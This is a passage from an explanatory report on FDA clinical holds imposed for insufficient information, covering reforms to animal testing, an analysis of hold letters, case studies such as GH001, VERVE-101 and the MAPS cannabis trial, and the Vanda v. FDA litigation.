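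The changes for antibodies are the most concrete. FDA's draft guidance of December 2025 identifies products for which companies could shorten or skip six-month toxicity studies in monkeys and other primates. According to FDA, a typical antibody program can use more than 100 primates at about $50,000 each, or over $5 million. FDA's April progress report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), lists the elimination of unnecessary six-month studies among the agency's achievements, although the antibody guidance was still a draft in March.

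A 2026 draft guidance on cancer drugs goes further and would let sponsors of certain biological products test in one relevant species instead of two, or submit a written risk assessment instead of a three-month primate study. RAPS's trade report, *FDA oncology draft guidance aims to reduce animal testing*, quotes the draft as limiting such assessments to products with well-understood targets. Where FDA would accept one species, a file without data from a second might have no gap. FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, the drug center's online inventory, lists other situations in which the center is open to fewer animals, fewer species or non-animal methods.

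The March 2026 draft also loosens the conditions for using a new method. In the 2010 schedule, FDA endorsed replacing standard tests with laboratory alternatives that had been validated and accepted by all the ICH regulators. FDA now writes that a method doesn't necessarily need validation before reviewers will consider it, and that an unvalidated method may be adequate for a specific concern if it suits the purpose. FDA still recommends validation, and wants companies to explain what question the method is meant to answer, how it relates to human biology and its technical reliability. For instance, a test for liver damage should contain the relevant types of liver cell and reproduce what they do in the body.

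On September 21, 2026, FDA issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations (FDA, 2026). The agency said the rule doesn't change evidentiary standards. It also published a database of 25 examples of new testing methods in use. In July, the House had passed a bill to require much the same rewording (Ripon Advance, *House advances Carter’s bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development*, 2026). The bill would give FDA a year from enactment to issue its rule (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The advocacy group Rise for Animals continued to support the bill after FDA issued its own rule (*FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In*, 2026).

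A sponsor still has to provide enough information to assess the risks, but it has more ways to do so. For the migraine tablet, little has changed so far. It is a chemical drug for healthy volunteers, and the 2005 calculation still starts with an animal NOAEL. A test on human liver cells can show the concentration at which the cells begin to die, but it doesn't directly give a safe dose in milligrams. To convert that concentration into a dose, the company would need a model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. FDA warned in 2005 that such models usually depended on several untested assumptions, and that most INDs didn't have detailed enough animal data to build a sound one. The March 2026 draft lists choosing a first human dose among the possible uses of the new methods, so the company could now propose a dose based on them, but it would have to convince FDA that the dose was reasonably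 safe.

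## What FDA's hold letters show was missing

FDA doesn't publish its hold letters because it has to keep INDs confidential. The public usually learns about a hold from the sponsor, if at all, and the sponsor chooses how much of the letter to describe. The best evidence on what FDA finds missing comes from a 2016 study by researchers who had access to the drug center's internal database. They read the hold letters for first-time INDs from fiscal 2013.

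### The letters of fiscal 2013

The drug center received 1,410 first-time INDs that year and put 125 of them on hold within the first 30 days. The researchers sorted the reasons into three kinds, and 39 of the holds involved more than one.

| Kind of problem | Holds that cited it | What was usually wrong | Signs of actual danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quality | 60 | Missing or inadequate test results for the drug | Some products had too many impurities |
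| Animal toxicology | 39 | Studies not done, or done badly | Worrying harm in animals in about a third |
| Clinical | 67 | Weak protection for subjects in the protocol | A known safety problem in five |

The most common quality problem, found in 22 of the 60 files, was that the sponsor hadn't provided a proper certificate of analysis for the active ingredient or the finished product. FDA therefore couldn't be sure what the subjects would be taking. The researchers described this as insufficient information to assess the risks to participants, which is nearly the wording of the rule.

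FDA is supposed to try to resolve problems before it orders a hold. A certificate of analysis is a short document, and a sponsor that already had a good one could presumably have emailed it the day FDA asked, so some of these sponsors probably hadn't done the tests.

Other gaps were bigger. Seven files lacked all or major parts of the manufacturing section. Two sponsors hadn't described what was in their placebo. People in the trial take the placebo, and FDA can't rule out a harmful ingredient if it doesn't know the ingredients.

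Most of the toxicology holds were also about gaps in the data. Sponsors hadn't tested the drug in one or more of the species that international guidance recommends, or the laboratory hadn't followed good laboratory practice. But in about a third of the 39, FDA considered the animal results too worrying to let people take the drug. In a few files, the margin between the animal and human doses was too small, or there was no NOAEL because every dose had harmed the animals.

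Clinical problems were the most common and are the hardest to classify. In five of the 67 holds with a clinical reason, people had already had safety problems with the drug or related drugs, and the sponsor hadn't dealt with them. In the other 62, FDA wasn't reacting to a safety signal seen in humans, and mostly objected to how the sponsor planned to protect the subjects. The protocol might be too loose about who could join, how doctors would record and treat side effects, or when they would stop giving the drug.

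Some of the 62 holds may have been for weak safeguards rather than missing information. Suppose a sponsor plans to check volunteers' blood once a month, and FDA thinks once a week is the minimum. FDA has the information it needs but thinks the plan is too dangerous, which points to the unreasonable-risk ground. If the sponsor hadn't mentioned blood tests at all, FDA could more easily use the insufficient-information ground. The researchers sorted the letters by scientific discipline, not by legal ground, so their figures don't separate these two situations.

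For the same reason, nobody can work out from this study how many of the 125 holds cited the insufficient-information ground. The figures do allow a rough count of holds where someone had already seen signs of danger. About 13 toxicology holds involved worrying harm in animals, and five clinical holds involved a known problem in people. Together that makes at most about 18 holds, or one in seven. The researchers didn't count the products with too many impurities, and including them would raise the total. Even so, FDA seems to have stopped most of these studies without evidence that the drug had harmed people or animals.

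In 48 of the 125 holds, FDA had already approved the active ingredient for another disease or in another formulation. FDA presumably knew a lot about these ingredients, but it could still find that the new file lacked something or that the new study needed better safeguards.

The study covers only one year and leaves out every hold that FDA imposed after a clinical trial had been allowed to start. It also reports that nine of the rare-disease holds had more than one kind of problem, which is more than its totals for the three kinds allow. This error is too small to change the overall picture.

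Many of the problems were fixable. Sponsors got 64 of the 125 holds lifted within a year, and the researchers wrote that sponsors often did this by sending missing information or improving the safeguards. For the other 61 holds, the figures don't show how many sponsors gave up and how many did the work but got bad results.

### Why the holds in the news look more dangerous

Company announcements give a very different impression of why FDA imposes clinical holds. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis et al., 2022) found 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer treatments from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 29 were for toxicity, only seven were for manufacturing, and three were for other reasons.

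Part of the difference is timing, because the 2013 figures cover the first 30 days of an IND, when nobody has yet taken the drug under it. Snyder and colleagues also counted holds on trials that were already running, where patients can get sick. One of their examples is JCAR015, Juno's cancer treatment made from engineered immune cells. The study went on hold in July 2016 after three of its 20 patients died. Juno at first blamed a drug used to prepare patients for the treatment, and the hold ended within days. Then two more patients died, the study stopped for good, and Juno switched to a different version of the therapy.

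"Toxicity" in Snyder and colleagues' paper also differs from "toxicology" in the 2013 study. The first category includes patient deaths, while the second covers problems with animal studies, most often that they were missing or inadequate. Cancer treatments also tend to be harsher than other drugs, so one would expect more holds for side effects.

Disclosure probably exaggerates the difference further. Snyder and colleagues found their holds by searching press releases and investor calls for the words "clinical hold". A listed company whose patients have died will almost certainly have to tell its investors, but a university scientist who left out a certificate of analysis has no investors to tell. A large drug company might decide that the same omission is too minor to announce, and Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted holds at large companies for this reason.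 They also couldn't include companies that had ceased to exist. CGTLive (2024) reported that Venkatesh and Pacifici faced a similar limit in their study of holds on cell and gene therapies, because only publicly traded companies have to disclose holds to shareholders.

FDA's own records suggest that this method can miss many holds. *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds* (Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues) examined quality problems in 358 INDs that FDA had put on hold between June 2016 and June 2021. Those INDs cover drugs for every disease, so they aren't directly comparable with the 39 cancer holds. But 211 of them were research INDs, few of which would ever come up on an investor call.

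Even among the disclosed holds, manufacturing problems were easier to fix. Sponsors resolved all seven manufacturing holds, compared with 18 of the 29 toxicity holds. Seven is a very small sample, but the difference is plausible because a company can repeat a test or describe its process better, while a treatment that has killed patients may have to be redesigned.

The same gaps seem to recur for years. Wonnacott, Lavoie and colleagues (2008), in *Investigational new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, reviewed hold letters from FDA's cell and gene therapy office and found similar deficiencies across many INDs. They hoped that telling sponsors about the common ones would reduce holds. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Technical and regulatory challenges in cell therapy products*, still listed manufacturing gaps and animal studies that don't support the proposed dose among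 the recurring problems. Their list is weaker evidence because much of it comes from Chinese guidelines and published cases, and they didn't count hold letters.

### GH001 and the rat airways

The best sources on what it takes to satisfy FDA once a hold is in place are the few sponsors that have described their holds from beginning to end. Statistics like these don't show that.

GH Research, an Irish company, is developing GH001, an inhaled form of the psychedelic mebufotenin (also called 5-MeO-DMT), for people whose depression hasn't responded to other treatments. In August 2023 it sent FDA an IND for a Phase 1 study in healthy volunteers, using its own new inhaler. At the end of the 30-day review, FDA imposed a hold. The legal ground is public in this case, unlike most, because GH Research (2023) quoted the reason FDA gave, section 312.42(b)(1)(iv), "Insufficient information to assess risks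 to human subjects".

The formal letter came in October. According to GH Research's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* for 2023, FDA asked for these things:

- an inhalation study in an animal other than a rodent, and another one in rats
- more information to verify the design of the inhaler
- updates to the investigator brochure

FDA wanted the animal studies because the company had earlier seen changes in the airway tissue of rats that inhaled the drug. This makes GH001 a less pure example of missing information than the citation suggests. FDA apparently couldn't tell whether the changes meant anything for people, and it used the insufficient-information ground instead of declaring the risk unreasonable. A worrying result can make a file insufficient by raising a question that the existing studies don't answer.

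When FDA put the US study of GH001 on hold, the company had already completed three trials of the inhaled drug, two of them in healthy volunteers, and was recruiting about 80 patients in Europe for a fourth. The European trials used another manufacturer's inhaler, and the US study was meant to connect their results to the new device. A volunteer could also feel well after a few doses and still have airway damage. The changes in the rats showed up under a microscope, and researchers don't normally take airway tissue from healthy people.

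The new animal studies took until January 2025. GH Research (2025) reported that the rats had the same airway changes as before, but none of the dogs had them at any dose. The company took this as support for its view that the problem was specific to rats. That's a reasonable reading, but somebody still had to decide whether rats or dogs were the better guide to humans. Without other information, FDA's guidance on first doses is to rely on the more sensitive species.

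GH Research sent its complete response in June 2025. The next month, GH Research (2025) announced that FDA had dropped every issue except one. FDA had no more questions about the dogs or the inhaler, but it wanted either more data on the rat findings or "further justification". The second option meant that the company didn't necessarily need a third rat study, because FDA was willing to consider a better argument about the results it already had.

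In January 2026, GH Research (2026) announced that FDA had lifted the hold, but didn't explain what had settled the last question. FDA may have received more data, or found the company's explanation convincing, or both. The rats' airways were no healthier in the second study, but FDA had more evidence for interpreting them.

### VERVE-101 and the untested edits

The public record shows no warning sign like the one in the GH001 file for the next case, VERVE-101, a gene-editing treatment for an inherited form of very high cholesterol. It's designed to lower cholesterol by changing a single letter of DNA in liver cells, which permanently turns off a gene called PCSK9. A patient who has a bad reaction therefore can't undo the edit, whereas they could stop taking a tablet.

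The developer, Verve Therapeutics, had already begun a trial in New Zealand and the United Kingdom when it asked FDA to let it treat patients in the US. FDA put the IND on hold in November 2022. Verve told investors the following month that FDA wanted three kinds of laboratory or animal data.

FDA wanted data on differences in the treatment's potency between human and non-human cells. If the treatment is much stronger in human cells, a dose that looks safe in animals could be too high for a person. FDA also wanted data on the risk of editing the germline (eggs or sperm), because a patient could then pass the change on to a child. Finally, it wanted to know whether the treatment made unintended edits in cells outside the liver.

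FDA also asked for the patient data from abroad and required Verve to change the American protocol by adding contraceptive measures and waiting longer between treating one participant and the next. These changes would limit the harm if the answers to the laboratory questions turned out to be bad, though they wouldn't answer any of those questions. With better contraception, an unwanted edit in a patient's sperm would be less likely to reach a child.

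Verve didn't say which legal ground FDA had cited, so its hold isn't a confirmed use of the insufficient-information ground. But most of FDA's requests were for data, and BioPharma Dive quoted Luca Issi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, who saw "theoretical concerns" in the letter and no troubling experimental findings. Three patients had received the treatment abroad by early November, and Verve had reported no side effects related to it. That was mildly reassuring, but results from three people can't reveal much about rare unintended edits, and certainly not about effects on any children they might later have.

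FDA lifted the hold in October 2023, after Verve Therapeutics (2023) submitted interim results from the patients abroad and answered the preclinical questions. The company's chief executive, Sekar Kathiresan, said in Fierce Biotech's *Verve's base editing hold lifted, starting a thaw on a regulatory blockade* that both were necessary because human data could address only some of the concerns and the rest required preclinical models.

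Kathiresan also described a lack of established standards. A sponsor of an ordinary tablet can look up roughly how many weeks of animal testing FDA expects. But Verve was the first company to bring FDA a treatment that does this kind of editing inside the body, so the company and the agency had to work out the standards as they went along. Verve learned some of what FDA expected by being put on hold, and it came away with what Kathiresan called a template for its later products.

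Six months after the hold ended, a different problem appeared when the sixth patient to receive a particular dose had a sharp rise in a liver enzyme and a severe drop in platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting. Verve Therapeutics (2024) reported that the patient had no symptoms and that both results returned to normal within days. The company still paused enrollment and gave priority to VERVE-102, a version with the same gene editor but a different fatty particle to carry it into the liver, because it believed the original particle had caused the problem.

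None of the preclinical requests that Verve had disclosed were about that particle. So FDA delayed the study for almost a year to get answers about editing, and the problem that stopped enrollment was apparently about delivery. The questions still had a point, since a harmful edit could take years to show up and would be permanent. But a sponsor that cures a hold has answered only the questions FDA thought to ask. The simpler request to space out the patients might have been more useful here. The patient's abnormal results appeared within four days of treatment, and a longer wait gives doctors time to notice such a reaction before they treat someone else.

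Beam Therapeutics, which also works on base editing, had a similar hold in 2022 when it wanted to test BEAM-201, an edited cell therapy for a type of leukemia. BioSpace's *Verve and Beam Face Regulatory Roadblocks with Next-Gen Base Editors* reports that FDA's requests included further analysis of certain unintended edits and more control data from the tests for genomic rearrangements, in which stretches of DNA end up in the wrong place. Control data show how often this happens in unedited cells, and without them it's hard to tell how much of the rearrangement the treatment caused. Beam had run the tests, but FDA didn't think it could interpret the results yet. By December 2022 FDA had let the study go ahead.

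### The cannabis trial, where little was missing

A third well-documented hold looks at first like another dispute over incomplete evidence. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a nonprofit, wanted to give smoked or vaporized cannabis to about 320 veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. It argued that many veterans were already using cannabis this way and that nobody had good data on whether it was safe or helped them. MAPS submitted the protocol in March 2021. FDA put the study on hold that May and issued five partial hold letters over the next three years.

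In the fifth letter, from December 2023, FDA objected to the dose, smoking, vaping and the inclusion of people who had never inhaled cannabis. MAPS appealed to the office above the division that had imposed the hold. MAPS published FDA's reply, *Appeal Denied* (2024), so outsiders can read FDA's reasoning in its own words.

FDA's reasoning was mostly about who should be exposed to a known risk, which belongs to the unreasonable-risk ground. Smoking was already known to harm the lungs, and FDA did not accept any claim that smoking or vaping was safe. It decided that the risk was not unreasonable for people with a serious condition who already smoked or vaped, as long as the consent form explained the dangers. It still refused to let people enroll if they were only considering inhaling cannabis.

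MAPS did have to justify the dose, which was up to 1.5 grams a day of strong cannabis, and FDA had accepted its justification by the time of the appeal. But FDA also wrote that cannabis of this strength is associated with a higher risk of psychosis and addiction, and it dealt with that risk by telling MAPS to describe it in the consent form.

MAPS formally lost the appeal but got most of what it wanted. It sent another response in October, and on November 7, 2024, FDA cleared the study to begin, with participants smoking the cannabis. MAPS (2024) disagreed that a five-week trial would put newcomers at unreasonable risk, but it changed the protocol to require that every participant have inhaled cannabis before.

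One part of the study stayed on hold, and this part does fit the insufficient-information ground. FDA no longer objected to vaping itself, but according to MAPS (2024), it needed more physical, mechanical and safety information about the vaporizer MAPS planned to use. The device might have been acceptable, but FDA couldn't assess it from the file.

By contrast, FDA didn't require MAPS to discover the cause of EVALI, a serious and sometimes fatal lung injury in people who vape, before starting the trial. MAPS argued that EVALI wasn't relevant because its product had no additives, which researchers have linked to the injury. FDA replied that the cause wasn't fully understood, so the consent form had to mention the risk. It also recommended that doctors follow participants for 90 days after their last exposure.

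MAPS or the manufacturer could describe and test a vaporizer in a reasonable time, but one small sponsor couldn't be expected to find the cause of EVALI.

MAPS said it would keep sending FDA information about the vaporizer. But two months later, in January 2025, it submitted an amended protocol that removed vaporizing, so FDA no longer needed to assess the device for this trial (MAPS, 2025).

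## Vanda v. FDA: how much the agency must show in court

GH Research and Verve got their holds lifted by answering FDA's questions. Vanda Pharmaceuticals refused to run the study FDA asked for and sued instead. A federal judge had to decide how much FDA must show when it stops a trial for lack of information.

### Three months but not twelve

Vanda licensed the drug tradipitant from Eli Lilly in 2012 and wanted to use it to treat gastroparesis, a chronic disorder in which the stomach doesn't empty properly. It causes nausea, vomiting and pain but isn't fatal. According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *Complaint to Set Aside Agency Action and for Declaratory Relief* (2019), the only drug approved in the United States for these symptoms carries a warning against taking it for more than twelve weeks.

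In September 2016, Vanda filed an IND for a four-week trial of tradipitant. It had tested the drug for six months in rats and three months in dogs, far longer than a four-week trial needs, and FDA let the trial go ahead.

In April 2018, Vanda proposed to extend the trial by 52 weeks, partly because some patients felt better on the drug and didn't want to stop. Vanda's rat study was long enough for such a trial, but FDA's guidance recommends a nine-month study in nonrodents, and Vanda's dog study lasted only three months.

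FDA said it would put the longer trial on hold but would accept an eight-week extension. Nobody would then take tradipitant for more than three months in total, which was as long as the dogs had taken it. Vanda agreed and withdrew the longer protocol because it feared that a hold would also stop the trial already underway. It then challenged FDA's position through the agency's dispute procedure. By Vanda's account, FDA rejected the challenge because the company no longer had a protocol on file for a trial of more than three months. So in September 2018, Vanda submitted a new 12-month study, partly to give FDA something to put on hold.

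FDA imposed the hold by phone on December 19, 2018, and sent a letter two days later. It was a partial hold, so Vanda could still give people tradipitant for up to twelve weeks. FDA cited the insufficient-information ground that applies to later-phase trials. It described the deficiency as "Insufficient information to assess risks to human subjects", because Vanda didn't have adequate nonclinical data for trials longer than three months. The last patient stopped taking the drug on January 7, 2019.

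The letter offered a compromise that would let Vanda start longer human studies sooner if it added extra dogs to the nine-month study. The laboratory would kill and examine these dogs partway through. Vanda saw this as worse, since more dogs would die. The company objected to killing young beagles for a study it thought had no scientific justification, though it didn't oppose all animal testing.

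### Vanda's objections and FDA's second explanation

Vanda sued in February 2019, arguing that FDA had met neither of the statute's two grounds for a hold: unreasonable risk, or a reason set by regulation. The agency had never found that tradipitant posed an unreasonable risk, and no regulation mentions nine months of dog testing.

Vanda also accused FDA of treating its guidance as binding, although an agency normally has to propose a binding rule publicly and take comments on it first.

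Vanda also argued on scientific grounds. It said that more than 600 patients had taken tradipitant without a worrying safety signal, and that the harmful effects in animals came at doses many times higher than people would take. Later in the case, it added that FDA hadn't shown that dog studies predict harm in humans at all.

FDA's letter gave little support for its decision. Officials wrote that the guidance "required" the nine-month study, though guidance can't require anything, and cited one scientific article in support. Just over a week after Vanda sued, FDA asked the court to send the decision back so that it could explain it properly. The court agreed, to "allow FDA to cure its mistakes".

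FDA kept the hold and wrote a much longer justification. One part discussed tradipitant itself and the results of Vanda's dog studies. The other defended nine months of nonrodent testing as the scientific minimum for long human trials. FDA cited research from 2006 to 2009, which had found six-month studies insufficient for judging long-term safety, and a 2015 study.

Vanda argued that FDA had made up these reasons after the lawsuit started. Courts generally reject justifications that an agency's lawyers think up during a case. But FDA staff had discussed the dog results with an internal policy council in December 2018, before Vanda sued, and reviewers had noted them as early as 2016. The judge therefore treated the new explanation as a fuller version of the old one and held in the alternative that it was a new decision with its own reasons.

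### What the judge decided

In January 2020, Judge John Bates ruled for FDA in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*.

Bates didn't rule separately on whether FDA needed a finding of unreasonable risk, but his description of the law implies that it didn't. He listed inadequate animal data among the reasons FDA can impose a hold, and wrote that FDA was "legally permitted" to stop the study if Vanda's submission lacked sufficient information. If FDA had to prove an unreasonable risk for every hold, the statute's second ground would have no purpose.

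FDA won the dispute over its guidance largely because of its second explanation, which justified the nine-month study from the scientific literature and cited the regulation as the agency's authority. By the time Bates ruled, the hold no longer depended on the guidance, and he declined to say whether Vanda would have had a good argument against the original letter. FDA can use guidance to tell companies what it will probably ask for, but if a company challenges the request, the agency has to defend it as if the guidance didn't exist.

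Vanda's cleverer version of this argument was that FDA had in effect rewritten its regulation by reading "nine months" into the vague words "adequate information". Bates replied that FDA had only decided what was adequate for one drug in one 12-month study. Agencies can work out what a vague standard requires case by case, and they would struggle to decide individual cases if every scientific judgment counted as a new rule.

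Vanda also argued that FDA's decision followed no standard. Bates accepted that "adequate information" is broad, but he treated that as a reason to give FDA more discretion. A court would step in only if FDA had drawn a "patently unreasonable" line. FDA would have had more trouble defending a demand for nine months of dog data for a four-week trial, because its own guidance recommends only four weeks of data.

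Bates gave two answers to the claim that FDA hadn't shown that dogs predict human harm. First, Congress and FDA had built the regulatory system on the assumption that animal results are relevant to people, so Vanda was really objecting to the statute and the regulations. Second, two strains of rat had reacted differently to tradipitant, and testing a second species could help FDA judge whether the effects were relevant to humans. Dogs were a sensible choice because Vanda itself had told FDA, in another IND, that the drug behaves similarly in dogs and people.

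The general scientific case is weaker than the legal one. The two sides argued over a paper by Broadhead and colleagues in which, in 62.5% of cases, longer dog studies revealed toxic effects that hadn't appeared in rodents. This is good evidence that dog studies can reveal effects that rodent studies miss, but it doesn't show how often those effects would also occur in people. Bates acknowledged that FDA hadn't cited studies for its statement that animal findings generally apply to humans, but he found enough support for it in the legal framework and "common sense". He only had to decide whether FDA's reasoning was rational, so he could uphold the decision without being sure that it was right.

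Vanda also found an FDA official who had disagreed with the agency's reading of one tradipitant study. In 2005, this official saw no significant adverse effects in it. But the same official wrote that the study hadn't adequately characterized the drug's potential toxicity. The two statements are compatible, because a study can find no harm and still be too limited to rule it out. In any case, Bates held that an old disagreement among staff didn't undermine the agency's decision.

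### The file has to stand on its own

Vanda also objected that FDA had added new studies to the record to support its own position while ignoring studies that favored Vanda. Vanda had cited some of those favorable studies in its complaint, and the Humane Society, which campaigns against animal testing, had cited others in a letter.

Bates wrote that Vanda's submission had to "stand on its own merits". FDA had to consider the studies Vanda included, and it had done so but found them unpersuasive. It didn't have to look for more evidence that might fill the gap, or let Vanda rebut the new studies before deciding. The Humane Society also asked to file a brief arguing that dogs are poor predictors and that computer models can do better. Bates refused, in part because the studies cited in the brief had never been before FDA.

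Vanda could easily have put its evidence before the agency by sending the studies with a written request to lift the hold. FDA would have had to answer the request within 30 days. Vanda never made such a request, which it called "redundant and pointless".

Vanda's frustration was understandable. Its chief executive had asked senior officials to reconsider on the day of the hold letter, and two weeks later an official who had taken part in the original decision refused. But Vanda said it wanted FDA to consider the studies, and Bates thought it self-evident that giving them to the agency would have achieved that. Vanda didn't do so, nor did it try the dispute procedure again once the hold was in place, though it could have.

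A sponsor that thinks a missing study is unnecessary should therefore make the argument to FDA in a formal response, with all its evidence, before it sues. Otherwise the court may never weigh that evidence.

After the ruling, Vanda said it would "determine the appropriate next steps", according to RAPS's *Court sides with FDA in Vanda clinical hold suit*, but the company didn't appeal.

### The warning signs in the dogs

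FDA cited insufficient information, but it also pointed to adverse findings in the three-month dog studies and compared tradipitant with a similar drug, casopitant. FDA thought the findings were compatible with short human trials, but it wanted to know whether the problems would get worse if dogs took the drug for longer.

Bates cited "specific adverse findings" in the three-month studies and in trials of similar drugs when he explained why FDA's demand for nine months of data was reasonable. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether FDA could have won if missing data had been its only ground.

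Suppose another company has six months of rat data and three months of dog data, as Vanda did, but all of its animals stayed healthy and similar drugs have caused no trouble. It asks to run a 12-month trial, and FDA refuses until the company has nine months of dog data.

FDA would have a good argument, because its regulation allows a hold when there isn't enough information to assess the risk, and a study in which dogs stay healthy for three months can't rule out damage that appears in month eight. The general evidence about short and long animal studies would apply to this drug too. But the company could argue that FDA had no reason specific to its drug and was just enforcing the guidance as a rule, which is what Vanda accused it of doing. FDA would probably still win, because Bates relied so heavily on the regulation's broad wording and the agency's scientific judgment. It would have a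 harder time if it wanted a new kind of test without similar research behind it.

The findings in dogs also didn't make this an unreasonable-risk case. FDA had known about them since 2016 and still let people take tradipitant for up to three months. Like the findings in rats' airways in the GH001 case, they made the missing study more important but didn't show that the drug was too dangerous to test.

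### Whether the deference survives *Loper Bright*

Judge Bates wrote that his deference to the FDA was "at the apex" because the dispute concerned science. Four years later, the Supreme Court changed how much judges should defer to agencies, but its ruling concerned the interpretation of statutes rather than scientific judgments.

From 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They also decide whether the statute gives the agency discretion and whether the agency used it in a reasoned way, according to Judge Edwards's (2024) summary of the new test in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. FDA*.

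Whether FDA may impose a hold for missing information is a question about the statute, so a court would now answer it without deferring to FDA. FDA should still win, because the statute explicitly accepts the reasons for holds that were already in the agency's rules in 1997.

Whether three months of dog data are enough to support a year of human dosing is a scientific question. Bates reviewed FDA's answer under the ordinary standard for agency decisions, which requires the agency to consider the evidence and connect it rationally to its conclusion. He also relied on a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency decides questions at the frontier of science. He didn't rely on *Chevron*, and *Loper Bright* left the ordinary standard in place.

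The word "sufficient" is harder to interpret because it comes from FDA's own regulation, and *Loper Bright*, which was about statutes, doesn't directly decide how judges should read agency rules. Bates cited a 2019 opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote that open-ended words such as "reasonable" and "feasible" give agencies broad discretion. On that view, a judge could read "sufficient information" without deferring to FDA and still conclude that the agency may decide, within reason, how much is sufficient. A sponsor would have a better chance if it could show that FDA had demanded something the rule doesn't cover, such as data unrelated to the subjects' safety.

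The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, has since ruled on two other disputes between Vanda and FDA. The rulings show how judges separate the two kinds of question, though neither dispute was about whether the hold was lawful.

The first grew out of the hold. In 2021, Vanda asked for "fast track" status for tradipitant in gastroparesis, which would have brought more help from FDA and a quicker review. To qualify, a drug for a serious condition must demonstrate the potential to address an unmet medical need. FDA thought the unmet need was for long-term treatment, and Vanda couldn't collect long-term data while the hold was in place. FDA also instructed its reviewers, in an internal checklist, not to grant fast track if the supporting data came from trials on hold.

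In December 2024, six months after *Loper Bright*, the appeals court upheld the refusal. It found that the statute allowed FDA to consider the hold, and that FDA's decision was not arbitrary. Vanda could have applied for short-term use, as FDA had suggested, or done the dog study. Vanda had now lost a second benefit because it hadn't done the study, even though FDA still hadn't found that long-term use was dangerous.

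In describing the background, Edwards mentioned only unreasonable risk as a basis for a hold. This would give a sponsor little support for arguing that missing information isn't enough, because the court was summarizing the law. The lawfulness of the hold wasn't before it, since Vanda hadn't appealed the 2020 ruling.

Vanda asked the Supreme Court to hear the fast-track case. In its reply brief, Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2025) attacked the appeals court's "deferential textual analysis", in effect accusing it of still deferring on the statute's meaning. The Supreme Court declined the case in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Review of FDA Denial of Vanda Stomach Drug*, 2025).

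FDA lost the second dispute, over its refusal to hold a hearing on Vanda's sleep drug Hetlioz as a treatment for jet lag. Arnold & Porter's *Lessons From Vanda v. FDA* (2025) explains that the court accepted FDA's reading of the statute, which let it deny a hearing when an application clearly couldn't succeed. But the court set the refusal aside in August 2025 because FDA hadn't shown that the evidence from Vanda's experts was "conclusively deficient". FDA had a heavier burden here than in the hold case. It had to show that Vanda's evidence couldn't possibly be enough, while Bates had only required a reasonable judgment that the animal data weren't enough yet.

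### The same drug for motion sickness

Vanda was also developing tradipitant to prevent vomiting from motion sickness, and FDA had put a partial hold on that program too. The hold limited one study to 90 doses per protocol, and Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes* described it as preventing studies longer than 12 weeks. Vanda sued over this hold separately.

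In October 2025, Vanda and FDA agreed to settle or pause several of their disputes. PharmExec (2025) reported that Vanda dropped that lawsuit and FDA promised a faster re-review of the hold. The deadline for the re-review was November 26, but FDA asked to move it to December 5 because of staff and leadership changes, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Provides Regulatory Update on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*.

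FDA lifted the hold that December. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* explains that FDA had come to agree with Vanda that motion sickness is an acute reaction that goes away by itself. Taking a pill before a boat trip isn't long-term treatment, even for someone who takes many trips, so Vanda didn't need another six-month dog study.

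FDA had changed its mind about how people would use the drug, which changed how much animal data it needed. Vanda didn't have to supply the missing animal data because FDA no longer considered it necessary for this use.

FDA approved tradipitant for motion sickness the same month, under the name Nereus. This was consistent with the hold on the gastroparesis study, in which volunteers would have taken the drug for a year. The approval was for occasional use, and it didn't show what happens to people who take the drug for that long.

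### The second gastroparesis lawsuit

FDA still wanted nine months of nonrodent data before Vanda ran the 52-week safety study it was seeking in gastroparesis patients. Vanda sued again on April 27, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Vanda says FDA gave two reasons for the hold.

In its report for the quarter that ended in June 2026, Vanda Pharmaceuticals described its refusal to do the nine-month study and FDA's refusal to approve tradipitant for gastroparesis.

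Vanda has a good argument against the second reason if FDA meant it literally. INDs exist to allow studies of unapproved drugs, so lack of approval alone can't be enough to stop a study. But FDA may have meant that weaker evidence of a benefit gives it less reason to let patients take an unknown risk for a year. One of Vanda's Phase 3 trials hadn't shown a statistically significant effect on nausea compared with a placebo, according to BioSpace's *After Letter to Commissioner, FDA Finally Gives Vanda Reason for Rejection*. Vanda is also challenging the refusal to approve the drug, in a separate case it brought in March 2026.

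Vanda now argues, as it couldn't in 2020, that the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 lets it use alternatives to animals in place of the dog study. When Bates told Vanda that its quarrel was with the statute, he quoted wording about animal tests that the act has since changed, so that part of his reasoning is now weaker. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would also interpret the new wording without deferring to FDA.

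But winning that point might not get the hold lifted. Even if the law lets Vanda use other methods, FDA can still judge whether the results are good enough to assess a year of dosing, and a court would probably defer to that judgment. In its summary of the lawsuit, Vanda mentions non-animal alternatives but doesn't describe any results from them that could replace the dog study.

Vanda also sued in 2022 for records of cases in which FDA had waived the nine-month study. FDA Law Blog's *Vanda Lay Litigation Industries, Inc* (2024) lists this suit among many others by Vanda. If FDA had waived the study for similar drugs, Vanda could argue that it was being treated unfairly, but FDA could cite the same waivers as proof that it doesn't treat the guidance as binding.

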